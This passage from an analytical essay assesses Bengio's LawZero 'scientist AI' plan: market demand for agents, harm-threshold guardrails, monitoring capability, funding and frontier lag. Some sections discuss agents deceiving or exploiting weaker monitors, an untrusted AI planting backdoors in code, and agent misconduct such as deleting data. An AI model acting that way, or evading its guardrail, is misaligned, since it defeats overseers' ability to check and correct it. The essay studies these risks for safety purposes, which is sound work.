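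The pattern has persisted. In August, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that people were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it, though "asking" was still the largest category outside work. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in late October, leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it probably understates business and technical uses.

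However, "doing" includes tasks that don't require an agent. Asking ChatGPT to edit a paragraph counts as doing, but the user wants only text, which a system can provide without planning or acting over many steps. A scientist AI with a suitable scaffold could probably do some of this work. The 56% therefore overestimates demand for agents among these users, although the same data miss many of the heaviest users of agents.

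Anthropic's measure is closer to delegation. It classes a conversation with its Claude models as *automation* if the user hands over the task, and as *augmentation* if the user and Claude work on it together. Anthropic (2026) classed 52% of conversations on its chat site in November 2025 as augmentation and 45% as automation. Augmentation had reached 53% by February, according to PPC Land, a trade publication.

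That looks like steady demand for advice and collaboration, but the work most suited to agents has been moving off the chat site. The Decoder reports that coding, the most common use at 35%, was moving to the API, which lets software call Claude directly and where the coding agent Claude Code accounts for a growing share. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) describes a broader shift over the past year from mostly conversation towards long tasks for agents.

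The June data also help separate intelligence from delegation, because people use the same models in different products. A typical chat that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session that does so has one human prompt. On Anthropic's 1-to-5 scale of how much Claude decided for itself, Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more to Claude Code within the same kinds of task. Among sessions that used Anthropic's Sonnet models, the gap was 0.26 points.

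People delegate more when the product makes it easy, even if the model is no more intelligent. Some of the difference between products may reflect who uses them, since a person who wants to delegate is more likely to open Claude Code. Even so, an equally intelligent scientist AI would still lack the ease of delegation that these users seem to be choosing.

About a third of conversations in chat and Cowork still ended in an answer, such as an explanation or guidance. Another third produced documents or other written work, and about a sixth produced code or technical work. A scientist AI could compete to provide the answers and perhaps some of the documents.

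A task's share of conversations can differ from its share of revenue, though. Among work conversations, those about building an app used more than three times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many as the median. Building an app therefore took at least 15 times as much computing as an explanation. Customers who pay by the token would pay proportionally more for the app, so a scientist AI could take over a large share of questions while most of the spending still went to agents.

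### What delegation delivers

Delegating more work to AI agents does not necessarily produce more useful output. To use invented numbers, a company's coding agents could write code three times as fast as its programmers used to, yet the company might release only 1.5 times as much software and get no more downloads.

Amdahl's law implies that half of the time behind a release originally went into work other than coding. That work would probably include deciding what to build, reviewing code and testing it. A scientist AI could help with the decisions. The flat downloads would suggest that much of the extra software wasn't worth building. Good advice could help with that problem too, but it would make the coding agents more useful.

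The company's programmers might still want to keep their agents, since a programmer who saves an afternoon by delegating benefits even if nobody downloads the program. But where people still have to do other steps, a faster agent isn't proportionally more valuable, because its work may just wait longer for the next person.

People also stay involved in valuable work. Anthropic matched work conversations to the occupations that usually do such tasks. Tasks from the best-paid third of occupations took 1.53 times as many turns as those from the lowest-paid third, and Claude produced 1.34 times as much output per turn. Anthropic reads this as a sign that AI augments such work more than it replaces people. Another explanation is that difficult tasks need more correction, in which case the extra turns would disappear as agents improve.

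Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 Claude users. Over the next decade, they mostly hoped to work with AI rather than be replaced by it, and wanted it to take over drudgery and leave them meaningful work. But over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. These users already give work to an AI company's product, so they aren't a neutral sample, but even they don't want to delegate everything.

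### Where equal intelligence is not enough

Even if a scientist AI were as intelligent as the best agent and cost the same, users would still choose the agent for tasks where a person can't react in time, as with the collision warning. When an intruder is copying files from a company's network, for example, the company needs something that closes the connection within seconds.

A scientist AI would also lose users to agents on long computer tasks made of many small steps. If repairing a program takes 200 steps and the programmer spends 30 seconds on each, she spends 100 minutes carrying out instructions. A cleverer adviser might find a repair with half as many steps, but she would still need 50 minutes to carry it out, and an equally intelligent agent could find the shorter repair too. Software is the clearest case, and the usage data suggest that coders are already moving from conversing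 with AI to delegating work to it.

A non-agentic AI also can't replace an agent for tasks that are too small to be worth a person's attention. A retailer might want to reconsider the prices of 5,000 products every day. At one minute per product, acting on even perfect advice would take about 83 hours of work a day. The advice could be valuable in total but not valuable enough for any single product to justify someone's time. If the retailer writes code that applies the advice automatically, the combined system is at least partly an agent.

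When a person has to act anyway, a non-agentic AI that is as intelligent as an agent could be enough. A surgeon will hold the scalpel whichever system she consults, and a judge has to sign the ruling. The same goes for decisions that take weeks to make but only minutes to carry out, such as accepting a job or choosing a school. Some people also want to do the work themselves. A son writing the speech for his father's funeral may welcome an honest opinion of his draft, but he doesn't want someone else to write it.

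Documents and analyses are intermediate cases. The user wants a finished text but may also want to shape it as it develops, so a system that needs 13 rounds may be better or worse for her than one that needs a single prompt. The quality of the adviser could decide these cases, but it couldn't decide those of the intruder, the program and the 5,000 prices, and Bengio doesn't claim otherwise. He told 80,000 Hours that the world is demanding agents, and he proposes building one on top of the honest predictor.

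## Guardrails and agents built on a scientist AI

Bengio also has two plans for combining a scientist AI with agents. The near-term plan is a guardrail that checks what existing agents propose to do, and the longer-term plan is a new kind of agent built around the Predictor. Neither plan requires users to give up agents, so how capable the scientist AI must be depends on the agents it has to check or compete with.

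### Setting the harm threshold

Suppose the shop owner lets an agent move her website, and the agent proposes deleting the old database as soon as it has made a copy. The guardrail estimates a 3% chance of losing orders if the agent deletes it now and 0.1% if it waits (all the numbers in these examples are invented). Deleting now raises the log-odds of harm by about 3.4, which is above the threshold α of 1, so the scaffold blocks the deletion.

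A threshold of 1 lets an action multiply the odds of harm by up to about 2.7. It would block an action that raises the chance of harm from one in a million to three in a million, but allow one that raises it from 20% to 35%. Tripling a one-in-a-million risk matters for a pandemic but hardly for a lost order, so one threshold can't suit every kind of harm. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the threshold is a "normative choice" that society should make according to the harm.

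Limiting how much risk each action adds doesn't limit the total risk. If each of 100 actions increased the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and the increases added up, the odds would grow about 22,000 times, and a one-in-a-million harm would reach about 2%. In their 2026 specification, Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second threshold for the whole period of use. They suggest dividing a total risk budget among the decisions, but leave the details to future work.

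The calculation also assumes that doing nothing is safe. If an agent tries to cut off an intruder who is copying files, blocking the agent gives the intruder more time. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need a separate analysis, and that an agent needs a cautious default action for when the guardrail rejects its first choice.

A weak guardrail can partly compensate by blocking more actions. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful. A capable guardrail might catch nine of the ten while blocking 0.1% of the harmless actions, or about 10. A weaker one might need a stricter threshold to catch nine, and so block 5% of the harmless actions, or about 500. If a person takes five minutes to review each blocked action, the capable guardrail creates about an hour and a half of work a day and the weaker one about 42 hours. Both miss one harmful action, but few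 people would keep using an agent that needed as much review as the second.

### Whether the guardrail must match the agent

The 2025 proposal required a guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agent could defeat a monitor that is "not as smart as the agent". But he also said in that interview that a guardrail needs less computing power than an agent because it specialises in predicting harm. Both statements can be true if the guardrail has to match the agent only at recognising harm.

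Judging an action is often easier than devising it. An accountant who couldn't have designed a complicated tax scheme can still see that it depends on a false invoice. Similarly, the guardrail for the shop owner's agent can recognize that deleting the only tested copy of a database is risky without knowing how to move a website. For harms this visible, the guardrail only has to meet a sufficiency bar, a level of capability that doesn't rise as the agent improves.

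The premise is much stronger when the harm is hidden or takes expertise to see. If an agent proposes a new compound, a guardrail with little information about toxicology can't predict whether it would damage the liver. Bengio gives the example of AI research, where he fears that an untrusted AI could plant backdoors in code too complicated for people to read fully. Detecting a backdoor could even be harder than planting one, because the guardrail has to search all the code for a flaw that could be anywhere in it.

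The more capable an agent is, the more capable its guardrail must be. A more capable agent works in more fields and makes plans whose effects are harder to foresee, so a guardrail that was good enough last year will miss more harms this year. The guardrail would need to improve at roughly the agent's pace, so the bar for predicting harm is parity with the agent. It would also need considerable generality, because a general agent can cause harm in almost any field.

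Critics on LessWrong, a forum for debate about AI and rationality, object that an agent could fool a less intelligent scientist AI about the purpose of its actions. One reply is that the guardrail should reject whatever it can't assess reliably. As agents improved, an outdated guardrail would then block more of their work without becoming less safe. But this depends on the guardrail detecting when its assessments are unreliable, and a successful deception would leave it confident in a wrong one. Bengio says he has a method for training a system to estimate its own reliability, but he doesn't offer a formal guarantee for it.

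A guardrail can be useful without being the only check. Wiblin pointed out that Anthropic uses its model Mythos to monitor Mythos because it is the most capable monitor available, although a company that doesn't trust a model has little reason to trust it to monitor itself. He argued that even a much less intelligent scientist AI would at least be an independent judge, and Bengio agreed.

Suppose 100 of an agent's proposed actions are harmful, 80 by mistake and 20 deliberately. A copy of the agent, used as a guardrail, catches 95% of the mistakes but none of the deliberate harm. A weaker but honest guardrail catches 60% of the mistakes and 40% of the deliberate harm. Alone, the copy catches 76 harmful actions and the honest guardrail catches 56. Together they catch about 86, assuming the honest guardrail also catches 60% of the mistakes that the copy misses. Adding the weaker guardrail therefore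 stops about ten more harmful actions, eight of them deliberate.

A project with a modest budget could plausibly build a useful additional guardrail, but is much less likely to build one that could replace all other checks on a frontier agent. Wiblin estimated that training a scientist AI as capable as the agent it monitors would roughly double the computing cost, and Bengio accepted the estimate.

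### How a guardrail affects demand for agents

A guardrail makes an agent less likely to do damage, and so more attractive to users who worry about damage. In the earlier example of a task that takes five human hours with a scientist AI, the agent was worth $780 before accounting for misconduct and the scientist AI was worth $545. If the user expects to lose $300 from misconduct, the agent is worth only $480 and she chooses the scientist AI. If a guardrail costs $5 per task and prevents 80% of that expected loss, the agent is worth $715 and she chooses it instead.

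In this example, the guardrail only needs to prevent a little over 23% of the expected loss to have this effect. A guardrail can therefore bring a cautious customer back to agents even if it is far less capable than one that would make agents safe. If a guardrail halved the expected harm from each task but led people to give agents three times as many tasks, total expected harm would rise by half.

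Many users would choose an agent anyway, perhaps because they would bear little of the damage. For them, a guardrail reduces harm without creating new demand. It should affect demand most among cautious buyers. Wiblin mentioned banks and the military, where one bad action can be disastrous, and Bengio expects early versions of the scientist AI to be used there. He also thinks reliability will become a crucial selling point for agents.

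LawZero's guardrail plan could increase demand for agents, but that alone does not make it a mistake. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described a guardrail for agents as a way of "enabling their safe deployment", and as a pragmatic option if society builds highly capable agents despite the risks. Bengio now hopes the guardrail will allow more time for his longer-term plan.

### Turning the Predictor into an agent

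Once a Predictor can estimate the consequences of actions, a simple loop can turn it into an agent:

1. The scaffold describes the goal and the current situation, and lists some possible actions.
2. For each action, it asks the Predictor how likely the goal is to be achieved and how likely harm is.
3. It discards actions with too high a risk of harm and carries out the most promising one left.
4. It adds what happened to the context and starts again.

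For the shop owner's website, the Predictor might return these estimates:

| Action | Chance of a successful move | Chance of losing orders |
|---|---|---|
| Switch servers immediately | 95% | 4% |
| Copy everything overnight, then switch | 90% | 0.6% |
| Move one page at a time | 70% | 0.2% |

The scaffold would have switched servers immediately, but a 1% limit on the risk of losing orders makes it choose the overnight copy. If the new disk fills up during the night, the scaffold reports this to the Predictor and queries it for the next step. The whole system pursues a goal, even though the Predictor is the same with or without the limit and has no goals of its own.

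In 2025 Bengio and colleagues warned that bad actors could use this loop to turn the scientist AI into an unguarded agent for military or economic purposes. They proposed to defend against this with technical guardrails, security around the system, and laws. Critics on LessWrong objected that even an ideal scientist AI could become a key component of a dangerous agent, and that it would do little to stop someone determined to release one. Bengio conceded to 80,000 Hours that somebody who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail, and said that preventing this takes international agreements.

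By April 2026 Bengio was presenting a guarded version of the loop as the next step after the guardrail. He said he had focused too much on non-agentic predictors when explaining his work. Developers now commonly train agents with reinforcement learning, which he thinks gives AI systems goals that nobody chose. He once showed a group of reinforcement learning researchers a slide that read only "Reinforcement learning is evil." His guarded agent would instead choose actions using the Predictor's estimates.

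He also wants the same neural network to propose actions and to judge their harm. If one developer trains an agent and another trains its guardrail, the agent might learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. A developer who controls both can avoid training the agent too hard in areas where the guardrail is uncertain. This could make the guardrail more reliable, but only for agents built this way, not for other companies' agents.

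### What the 2026 theorem covers

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his mathematics would protect the agent as well as the Predictor. He said that either would have an exponentially small probability of achieving a "challenging and harmful" goal, meaning one that a randomly initialised neural network could achieve only by incredible luck. But the theorem in the paper that Bengio and colleagues published in July covers only the Predictor's own misalignment, and the paper leaves the safety of agents built on the Predictor to future work.

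Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm its users. Suppose causing severe harm to 100 users would require the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 critical messages to each of them, or 10,000 in all. Suppose also that 1% of Predictors with about the same training error would make any given one of these mistakes. If the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or one in 10^20,000. They stress that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

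The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent in practice. A guardrail that had never learned to recognise gradual manipulation could misjudge most of the messages for that reason, even without a hidden goal. The theorem can allow for correlated mistakes, but only by making the share of dangerous Predictors larger, and nobody can yet compute that share directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

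The theorem also measures danger against the Bayesian posterior, the best estimate the data allow, rather than against the truth. If the data contain too little about a hazard, even a perfect Predictor will underestimate it. The theorem doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, or deliberate misuse. It addresses whether the guardrail is corrupt, but a buyer also needs to know whether it is accurate, and a small budget makes it less so.

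An agent raises further problems because it searches for actions that score well. Bengio and colleagues say that defining harm well enough to withstand this search would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They don't need a perfect definition for the Predictor, because its training never rewards it for getting around the definition. But a scaffold that compares thousands of plans may well find one that achieves the goal and causes damage the definition leaves out. The scaffold would then favour that plan even though all the Predictor's answers were honest.

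### Other objections from LessWrong

Some critics argue that the scientist AI will be inaccurate if it makes predictions as though its answers had no effect. This is a fair objection to one of the 2025 suggestions, that the system make predictions about an imagined world where it doesn't exist or doesn't affect anything. In the 2026 version, the system instead predicts what would happen if it released a particular answer.

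Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. Publishing a probability *q* frightens depositors and raises the chance of failure to 0.1 + 0.5 × *q*. A forecast of 10% would be wrong, because publishing it would raise the true chance to 15%. The only forecast that stays correct is 20%, since 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2.

Other questions have several self-fulfilling answers. For example, voters might elect whichever candidate a trusted AI predicts will win. The scaffold then has to choose between the answers using explicit criteria that people can audit, such as which one carries less risk of harm. This answers the objection about accuracy, but it gives the system as a whole some influence over the outcome.

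Another criticism is that the system could influence the world through its answers and later learn from the results, which would serve as a form of memory. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor keeps no memory between questions. The results may become part of a later data set, but training never rewards a Predictor for having caused them. This removes the incentive to steer the world, but the answers could still affect later training data by accident. If a pessimistic forecast led doctors to stop testing a treatment, the next version would have less evidence to correct the forecast.

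Critics also doubt that natural language is precise enough for this kind of reasoning. Bengio answers that a good Predictor will consider several interpretations of a vague statement, which moves its probabilities away from 0 and 1 and makes the guardrail more likely to reject the request. That seems right for safety, but vaguely defined harms would then make the system less useful. If a hospital told its guardrail to prevent "distress", the guardrail would probably block a lot of ordinary medical advice.

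### Which agents this would displace

If the longer-term plan succeeds, new agents would displace those trained by current methods, but people would use agents as much as before, and perhaps more. Strategic displacement would also mean something different, because developers could stop building one type of agent without building fewer powerful agents overall.

Whether that is enough depends on where the danger comes from. Replacing the training method could remove most of the danger if it comes mainly from goals that training creates by accident. But if it comes from what people do with powerful agents, an agent that reliably serves its owner could make things worse. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than loss of control, partly because he now sees a way to prevent the latter.

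The plan answers one objection from LessWrong, that no government or large company would be satisfied with a non-agentic system while rivals had agents. But it does so by competing directly with those agents, which requires matching their practical competence. Two competing agents would save a user about the same amount of time, so she mostly cares about how often each completes the task, what it costs, and how much damage she expects it to do.

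In the earlier example of a $1,000 task, if a conventional agent succeeds 80% of the time and both agents cost $20, the guarded agent's required success rate depends on the losses the user expects from misconduct. If those are $30 from the conventional agent and $5 from the guarded one, the guarded agent must succeed at least 77.5% of the time to match it, so its safety makes up for a success rate only 2.5 percentage points lower. If the expected loss from the conventional agent were $300, 50.5% would be enough, but few users expect losses that large.

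On long tasks, even a small difference in skill matters. If a task has 50 steps that all have to succeed, an agent that completes 80% of such tasks fails at about 0.45% of steps. The guarded agent could fail at no more than about 0.51% of steps. If it failed at 1%, it would complete only about 60% of tasks. The agent's success rate would fall further each time the guardrail wrongly blocked a necessary step.

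Bengio expects his approach to produce a more capable system than current methods do, given the same data and computing power. The system would have to reason in explicit steps that it can check, and it would look for causes, which tend to stay the same when circumstances change. For example, an agent that understands what a server setting does should cope better with an unfamiliar control panel than one that has only learned where to click. Wiblin was sceptical, since AI companies would presumably invest more in the approach if it worked better. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to their current methods. Their disagreement can't be settled without a trained system.

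Bengio said the full agent would probably need as much computing power as the most advanced models, which LawZero, his "little nonprofit", couldn't provide. He said training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions. LawZero instead plans to produce evidence that could persuade companies, governments or philanthropists to pay for one. It would train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It would also fine-tune larger existing models and measure whether they become more honest without losing capability.

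This makes the target much easier to reach on a modest budget, because a demonstration has to convince funders but doesn't have to win users. Its results may still be hard to interpret. LawZero has found that most open-weight models score worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. A drop in scores might therefore be only weak evidence against the scientist AI method. And good results from small models wouldn't show that a large one could match the best agents at 50-step tasks, which is what users would pay for.

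## Whether replacing agents requires frontier generality

A scientist AI could win over toxicologists, insurers and town planners and still leave the race to build agents untouched. Strategic displacement requires developers or governments to build or permit fewer powerful agents, and there is a short argument that no modestly funded project can bring this about:

1. Demand goes mostly to the most capable system.
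2. People use agents for too many different things for a set of narrow systems to replace them.
3. Frontier generality, meaning frontier-level performance on most kinds of intellectual task, costs more than a modest budget can buy.
4. So a modestly funded scientist AI cannot achieve strategic displacement.

The cheap-entry argument holds only if a small project can afford a level of capability that users will accept. The argument that replacing agents requires frontier generality implies that users will accept only frontier capability. It also assumes that agents are displaced through the market rather than through government restrictions.

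### Demand for models below the frontier

Developers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, can easily switch between models from different companies, so their choices are good evidence of what they will pay for. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue used OpenRouter's data to compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers don't publish the weights. According to MIT Sloan, closed models processed nearly 80% of the tokens, even though open models cost 87% less to run and reached about 90% of closed models' performance on release. ITPro reports that closed models took roughly 96% of the revenue. Closed models therefore earned about six times as much per token as open ones.

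Nagle doesn't read this as strong support for premise 1, though it appears to be. In the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, he writes that closed models dominate, "but not necessarily because they're better". If he is right, some demand goes to familiar suppliers rather than to the most capable system, which would weaken premise 1. That wouldn't help a scientist AI, because LawZero is less familiar than any of those suppliers. Customers who ignore an open model that is nearly as good and costs about an eighth as much might also ignore a scientist AI that matched the frontier.

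Customers may have a better reason to pay for closed models, though. In the earlier example, an agent completes a $1,000 task 80% of the time for $20, so it is worth $780 to the user on average. An agent with 90% of that success rate and an 87% lower price would complete the task 72% of the time for $2.60, and would be worth about $717. It saves $17.40 but reduces the expected value of the work by $80. The cheaper agent is the better choice only if the task is worth less than about $218. Benchmark scores aren't success rates, so the example is only illustrative, but people with valuable work can have good reason to pay much more for the last 10% of performance.

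Usage has since shifted heavily toward open models. PaperAgent's *What 1,000 Trillion Tokens Reveal About the Rise of Open‑Source LLMs* summarises a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, which found that open models accounted for about a third of usage. In June, the investor Tunguz (2026) put their share at 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that he could classify as open or closed. Some of this usage may come from developers trying out new models, because token use surges after each launch. Tunguz also cautions that OpenRouter covers only part of the AI economy.

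Closed models no longer process most of the tokens on OpenRouter, but they probably earn most of the revenue. If they still earned six times as much per token, their 30.9% of tokens would bring in about 73% of the revenue. Revenue matters more than token share for strategic displacement because it funds the next model.

The shift towards open models also offers limited encouragement for a scientist AI, because a developer who is content with a model below the frontier can use it to run a cheap agent. A scientist AI therefore has to compete with cheap agents as well as the best ones. Role-play dominates the use of open models, according to PaperAgent's summary, and a system that only estimates probabilities and explains them has little to offer role-play users. The study also found that usage responds little to price, which suggests that LawZero couldn't attract many users just by charging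 less.

Anthropic's recent results offer another test of premise 1. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports revenue of $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third, so quarterly growth fell from 147% to 45%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi links the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals'. Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for products such as Claude Code is nearing saturation.

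If thezvi is right, customers notice when a rival's model is better, but they don't all leave at once. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) point out in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* that many customers aren't locked into long-term contracts, so they could have left. Yet Anthropic added $5.2 billion in quarterly revenue. Premise 1 seems too strong for companies close to the frontier, which can fall slightly behind and keep growing. It is much more plausible for a supplier that is years behind.

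### How many uses make up the demand

Premise 2 would be weak if a few uses made up most of the demand for agents, because a few specialised systems could then serve most of it. There is some evidence that demand is this concentrated. Programming accounted for over half of usage in the OpenRouter and a16z study, and it was also the most common use of Claude's chat site.

Anthropic's revenue is fairly concentrated too. Muppidi and Hirsch report that five customers supplied about 25% of it in the nine months to September, an average of about $1.7 billion each. But a few large customers can still have many uses for Claude. Anthropic didn't name the five, and any that build Claude into their own products may be serving people with thousands of different needs.

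The other 75% comes from a much larger group. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over a year, up from just over 950 the year before. It adds that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier would now be spending about $900. One would expect this growth if companies adopt an agent for one job and then find others for it, but they may simply be doing much more of the first job.

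Meeting most of the demand for agents could take many narrow systems. Suppose, hypothetically, that people use agents for 100 things, with the second most common use half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. Narrow systems for the five most common uses would cover 44% of the demand, and ten systems would cover 56%. Covering 87% would take 50 systems, many of them built for uses too rare to repay the cost. Users would also have to know which system to consult, while a general agent can take on any of these tasks.

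Concentrated demand wouldn't help a scientist AI much, because the largest use of agents is coding, where users have good reason to delegate. If coding makes up half of all spending on agents, and a scientist AI takes 5% of that half and 40% of the rest, it would take 22.5% of the total. That would be a major commercial success for LawZero, but a developer that lost 22.5% of its revenue and then grew at Anthropic's third-quarter rate would recover the loss in about two months.

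The same loss would do more damage if the market stopped growing. According to Muppidi and Hirsch, Anthropic has signed contracts for computing power and other infrastructure worth up to $807 billion. Understanding AI estimates that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup that spending. If its revenue levelled off well below that level, losing a fifth of it might force the company to train fewer models. So a scientist AI has a better chance of achieving strategic displacement if demand for agents is already close to its limit.

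Premise 2 rules out only narrow systems, and a scientist AI would be general by design. General systems are now easy to obtain, since anyone can download an open-weight model that answers questions on almost any subject, but generality at the frontier is expensive. The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 1. If users would accept a general system somewhat behind the frontier, the conclusion wouldn't follow even if premises 2 and 3 were both true.

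### What LawZero can afford

LawZero launched with $30 million from donors. The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* put the total at more than $35 million after a grant from the Gates Foundation, and Bengio gave 80,000 Hours about the same figure in April 2026. He was "pretty confident" that government money would soon raise the total to hundreds of millions, which he called "still peanuts" compared with what the leading companies have.

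In September, Canada and Germany promised LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* puts Canada's share at 150 million Canadian dollars and Germany's at 100 million euros (more than 160 million Canadian dollars). BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* describes the money as "secured", but LawZero's announcement says "up to", so the final amount may be smaller.

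The money has to cover more than training. LawZero plans to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada with the data centre companies Hypertec and 5C. *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported in February that the lab wanted to grow to over 200 staff. If each cost 200,000 Canadian dollars a year (an invented figure), three years of salaries would take 120 million, leaving at most 180 million for computing and everything else.

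Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express, or about $49 million a day. At roughly 1.4 Canadian dollars to the US dollar, the whole Canadian and German commitment would have covered four to five days of that spending. The comparison is slightly unfair because much of Anthropic's spending goes on running Claude for customers. But Bengio himself estimates that a full-scale model would cost billions, so he accepts premise 3, at least for a scientist AI trained from scratch.

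### Two cheaper experiments

LawZero's two sets of experiments both avoid that cost, but each gives up something that a full-scale model would have:

| | Small model from scratch | Existing model, fine-tuned | Full-scale model from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Within LawZero's budget | Within LawZero's budget | Billions of dollars |
| Expected capability | Far below the frontier | Close to that of the original model | Close to the frontier |
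| Mathematical guarantee | Possible, if training meets the conditions | Lost | Possible, if training meets the conditions |

Bengio expects the small models to be too weak to compete with leading ones. But each is paired with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data, so any gain in honesty would have to come from the method.

When fine-tuning an existing model, LawZero would prefer one that hasn't been through reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model should be much more capable than the small models, but it loses the guarantee, which relies on training starting from a random network that can't do anything difficult, whether harmful or not.

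Bengio thinks the fine-tuned version will "probably" be safe anyway, depending on how much fine-tuning it gets. He hopes to see scores on tests of deception improve as the fine-tuning continues. That would be useful evidence, but other developers offer the same kind for their own safety training. Many buyers might not mind, because few will choose a product because of a theorem about it, but a government deciding whether to trust the system with something dangerous has more reason to care.

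Bengio's team saw benchmark scores drop after light fine-tuning on anything, which will make it harder to show that honesty doesn't reduce capability. A control could help separate this drop from the effect of the method. Suppose a model scores 80 at first, 74 after fine-tuning on ordinary text, and 73 after the same amount of scientist AI training. Only one of the seven lost points would then be due to the method. But a customer comparing published scores would still see 73 against 80.

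Even if Bengio is right that his method gets more capability from the same computing power, the advantage would have to be very large to refute premise 3. If a frontier training run costs $2 billion and LawZero can spend $100 million, the method would have to match the frontier run's capability at one-twentieth of the cost. Bengio hasn't claimed an advantage close to that. If the method did work that well, a company with 20 times the money could copy it and move ahead again.

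### Persuading someone richer

Bengio has wanted somebody richer to train the full-scale model since he launched LawZero in 2025, when TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quoted him as saying that the point was to "demonstrate the methodology". The four-premise argument doesn't apply to this plan, because the scientist AI that competed with agents would no longer be modestly funded. But the plan's success wouldn't show that the cheap-entry argument was right either, because the modest budget would have paid only for a demonstration and somebody else would have funded the model that competed with agents.

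LawZero's managers seem comfortable with not displacing other companies' models. Sam Ramadori, its executive director, said the staff would open champagne if everyone else's models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product. His colleague Catherine Saine hopes to build the method into the models of other companies, such as Toronto's Cohere. She mentions a completely new alternative to ChatGPT or Claude only as a possibility "at the end". Both spoke to Patriquin (2026) for *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, when LawZero had about 40 staff.

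A leading AI company is probably harder to persuade than one that is behind. Wiblin pointed out in the 80,000 Hours interview that moving a fifth of its staff onto the new method could put a company behind its main rival if the method failed. The incentive to stay on the current path is strong. According to thezvi, Anthropic claims in its share prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve itself. Wiblin suggested that a company already losing the race would have less to lose and might leap ahead. Bengio found this plausible, but neither could name a good candidate.

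Bengio would prefer a coalition of governments to pay, partly because he doesn't want one company or country to control the most powerful AI. Governments can also consider the benefits of safety to people who aren't customers. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, already supports replacing agents, describing LawZero's design as an alternative to "potentially uncontrollable autonomous AI agents". However, Germany's 100 million euros is still far from billions.

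### A target that keeps moving

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results on many benchmarks into a single score. By Epoch's estimates, the best score has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year, so one can convert a delay into a gap. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. If the trend continues, two developers who follow the frontier at different distances would be in these positions:

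| Time behind the frontier | Points behind | Reaches 167 in |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | About 5 | January 2027 |
| 18 months | About 22 | March 2028 |

Both developers eventually reach any fixed level that the frontier has reached, but they never catch up with the frontier itself. GPT-5 scored 150 when OpenAI released it in August 2025. By September 2026, a system fixed at that level was 17 points behind the frontier, so anyone who needed the best system would have ruled it out. It would still be good enough for anyone who needs only a score of 150, however far the frontier advances.

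The index averages over many subjects, so it is only a rough guide to usefulness. A system 17 points behind may be good enough at checking drug interactions but very poor at repairing software. A hospital sets its standard by how many errors it can tolerate, so LawZero would have to test the system on the hospital's own cases.

Many users' standards also rise, but more slowly than the frontier. Suppose a law firm needs the equivalent of 160 points now and five more each year, as its clients get used to better work. A scientist AI 18 months behind Astra would start at about 145 points. It would close the gap by nine or ten points a year and meet the firm's standard after about 19 months.

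How far a developer lags behind the frontier depends largely on its budget. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frontier training run costs $2 billion today, that this cost doubles every year, and that better methods and chips cut the cost of reaching any given capability level by two-thirds each year. Last year's frontier model cost $1 billion, and matching it now would cost $333 million. The frontier model of two years ago cost $500 million, and matching it now would cost $56 million. A project with $100 million can therefore reach the frontier level of between one and two years ago.

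More exactly, if a frontier run costs *S* and the smaller project can spend *b*, the lag in years is

ln(*S* / *b*) / ln(2 × 3).

With *S* at $2 billion and *b* at $100 million, the lag is about 20 months, or 24 points. A year later, *S* has doubled to $4 billion and the lag has grown to about 25 months, or 30 points. The fixed-budget project still improves by about nine points a year because costs fall, so it keeps passing new sufficiency bars. But the frontier improves faster, and the project would have to double its budget every year to stay 20 months behind.

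Fine-tuning an open-weight model avoids most of this, because another developer has already paid for the expensive training. If the best open-weight model is four months behind the frontier and LawZero needs two months to fine-tune it, the result is six months behind, or about seven points. That is close enough for many uses. But the project then gives up the guarantee and depends on someone continuing to publish strong models.

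### Whether it would arrive in time

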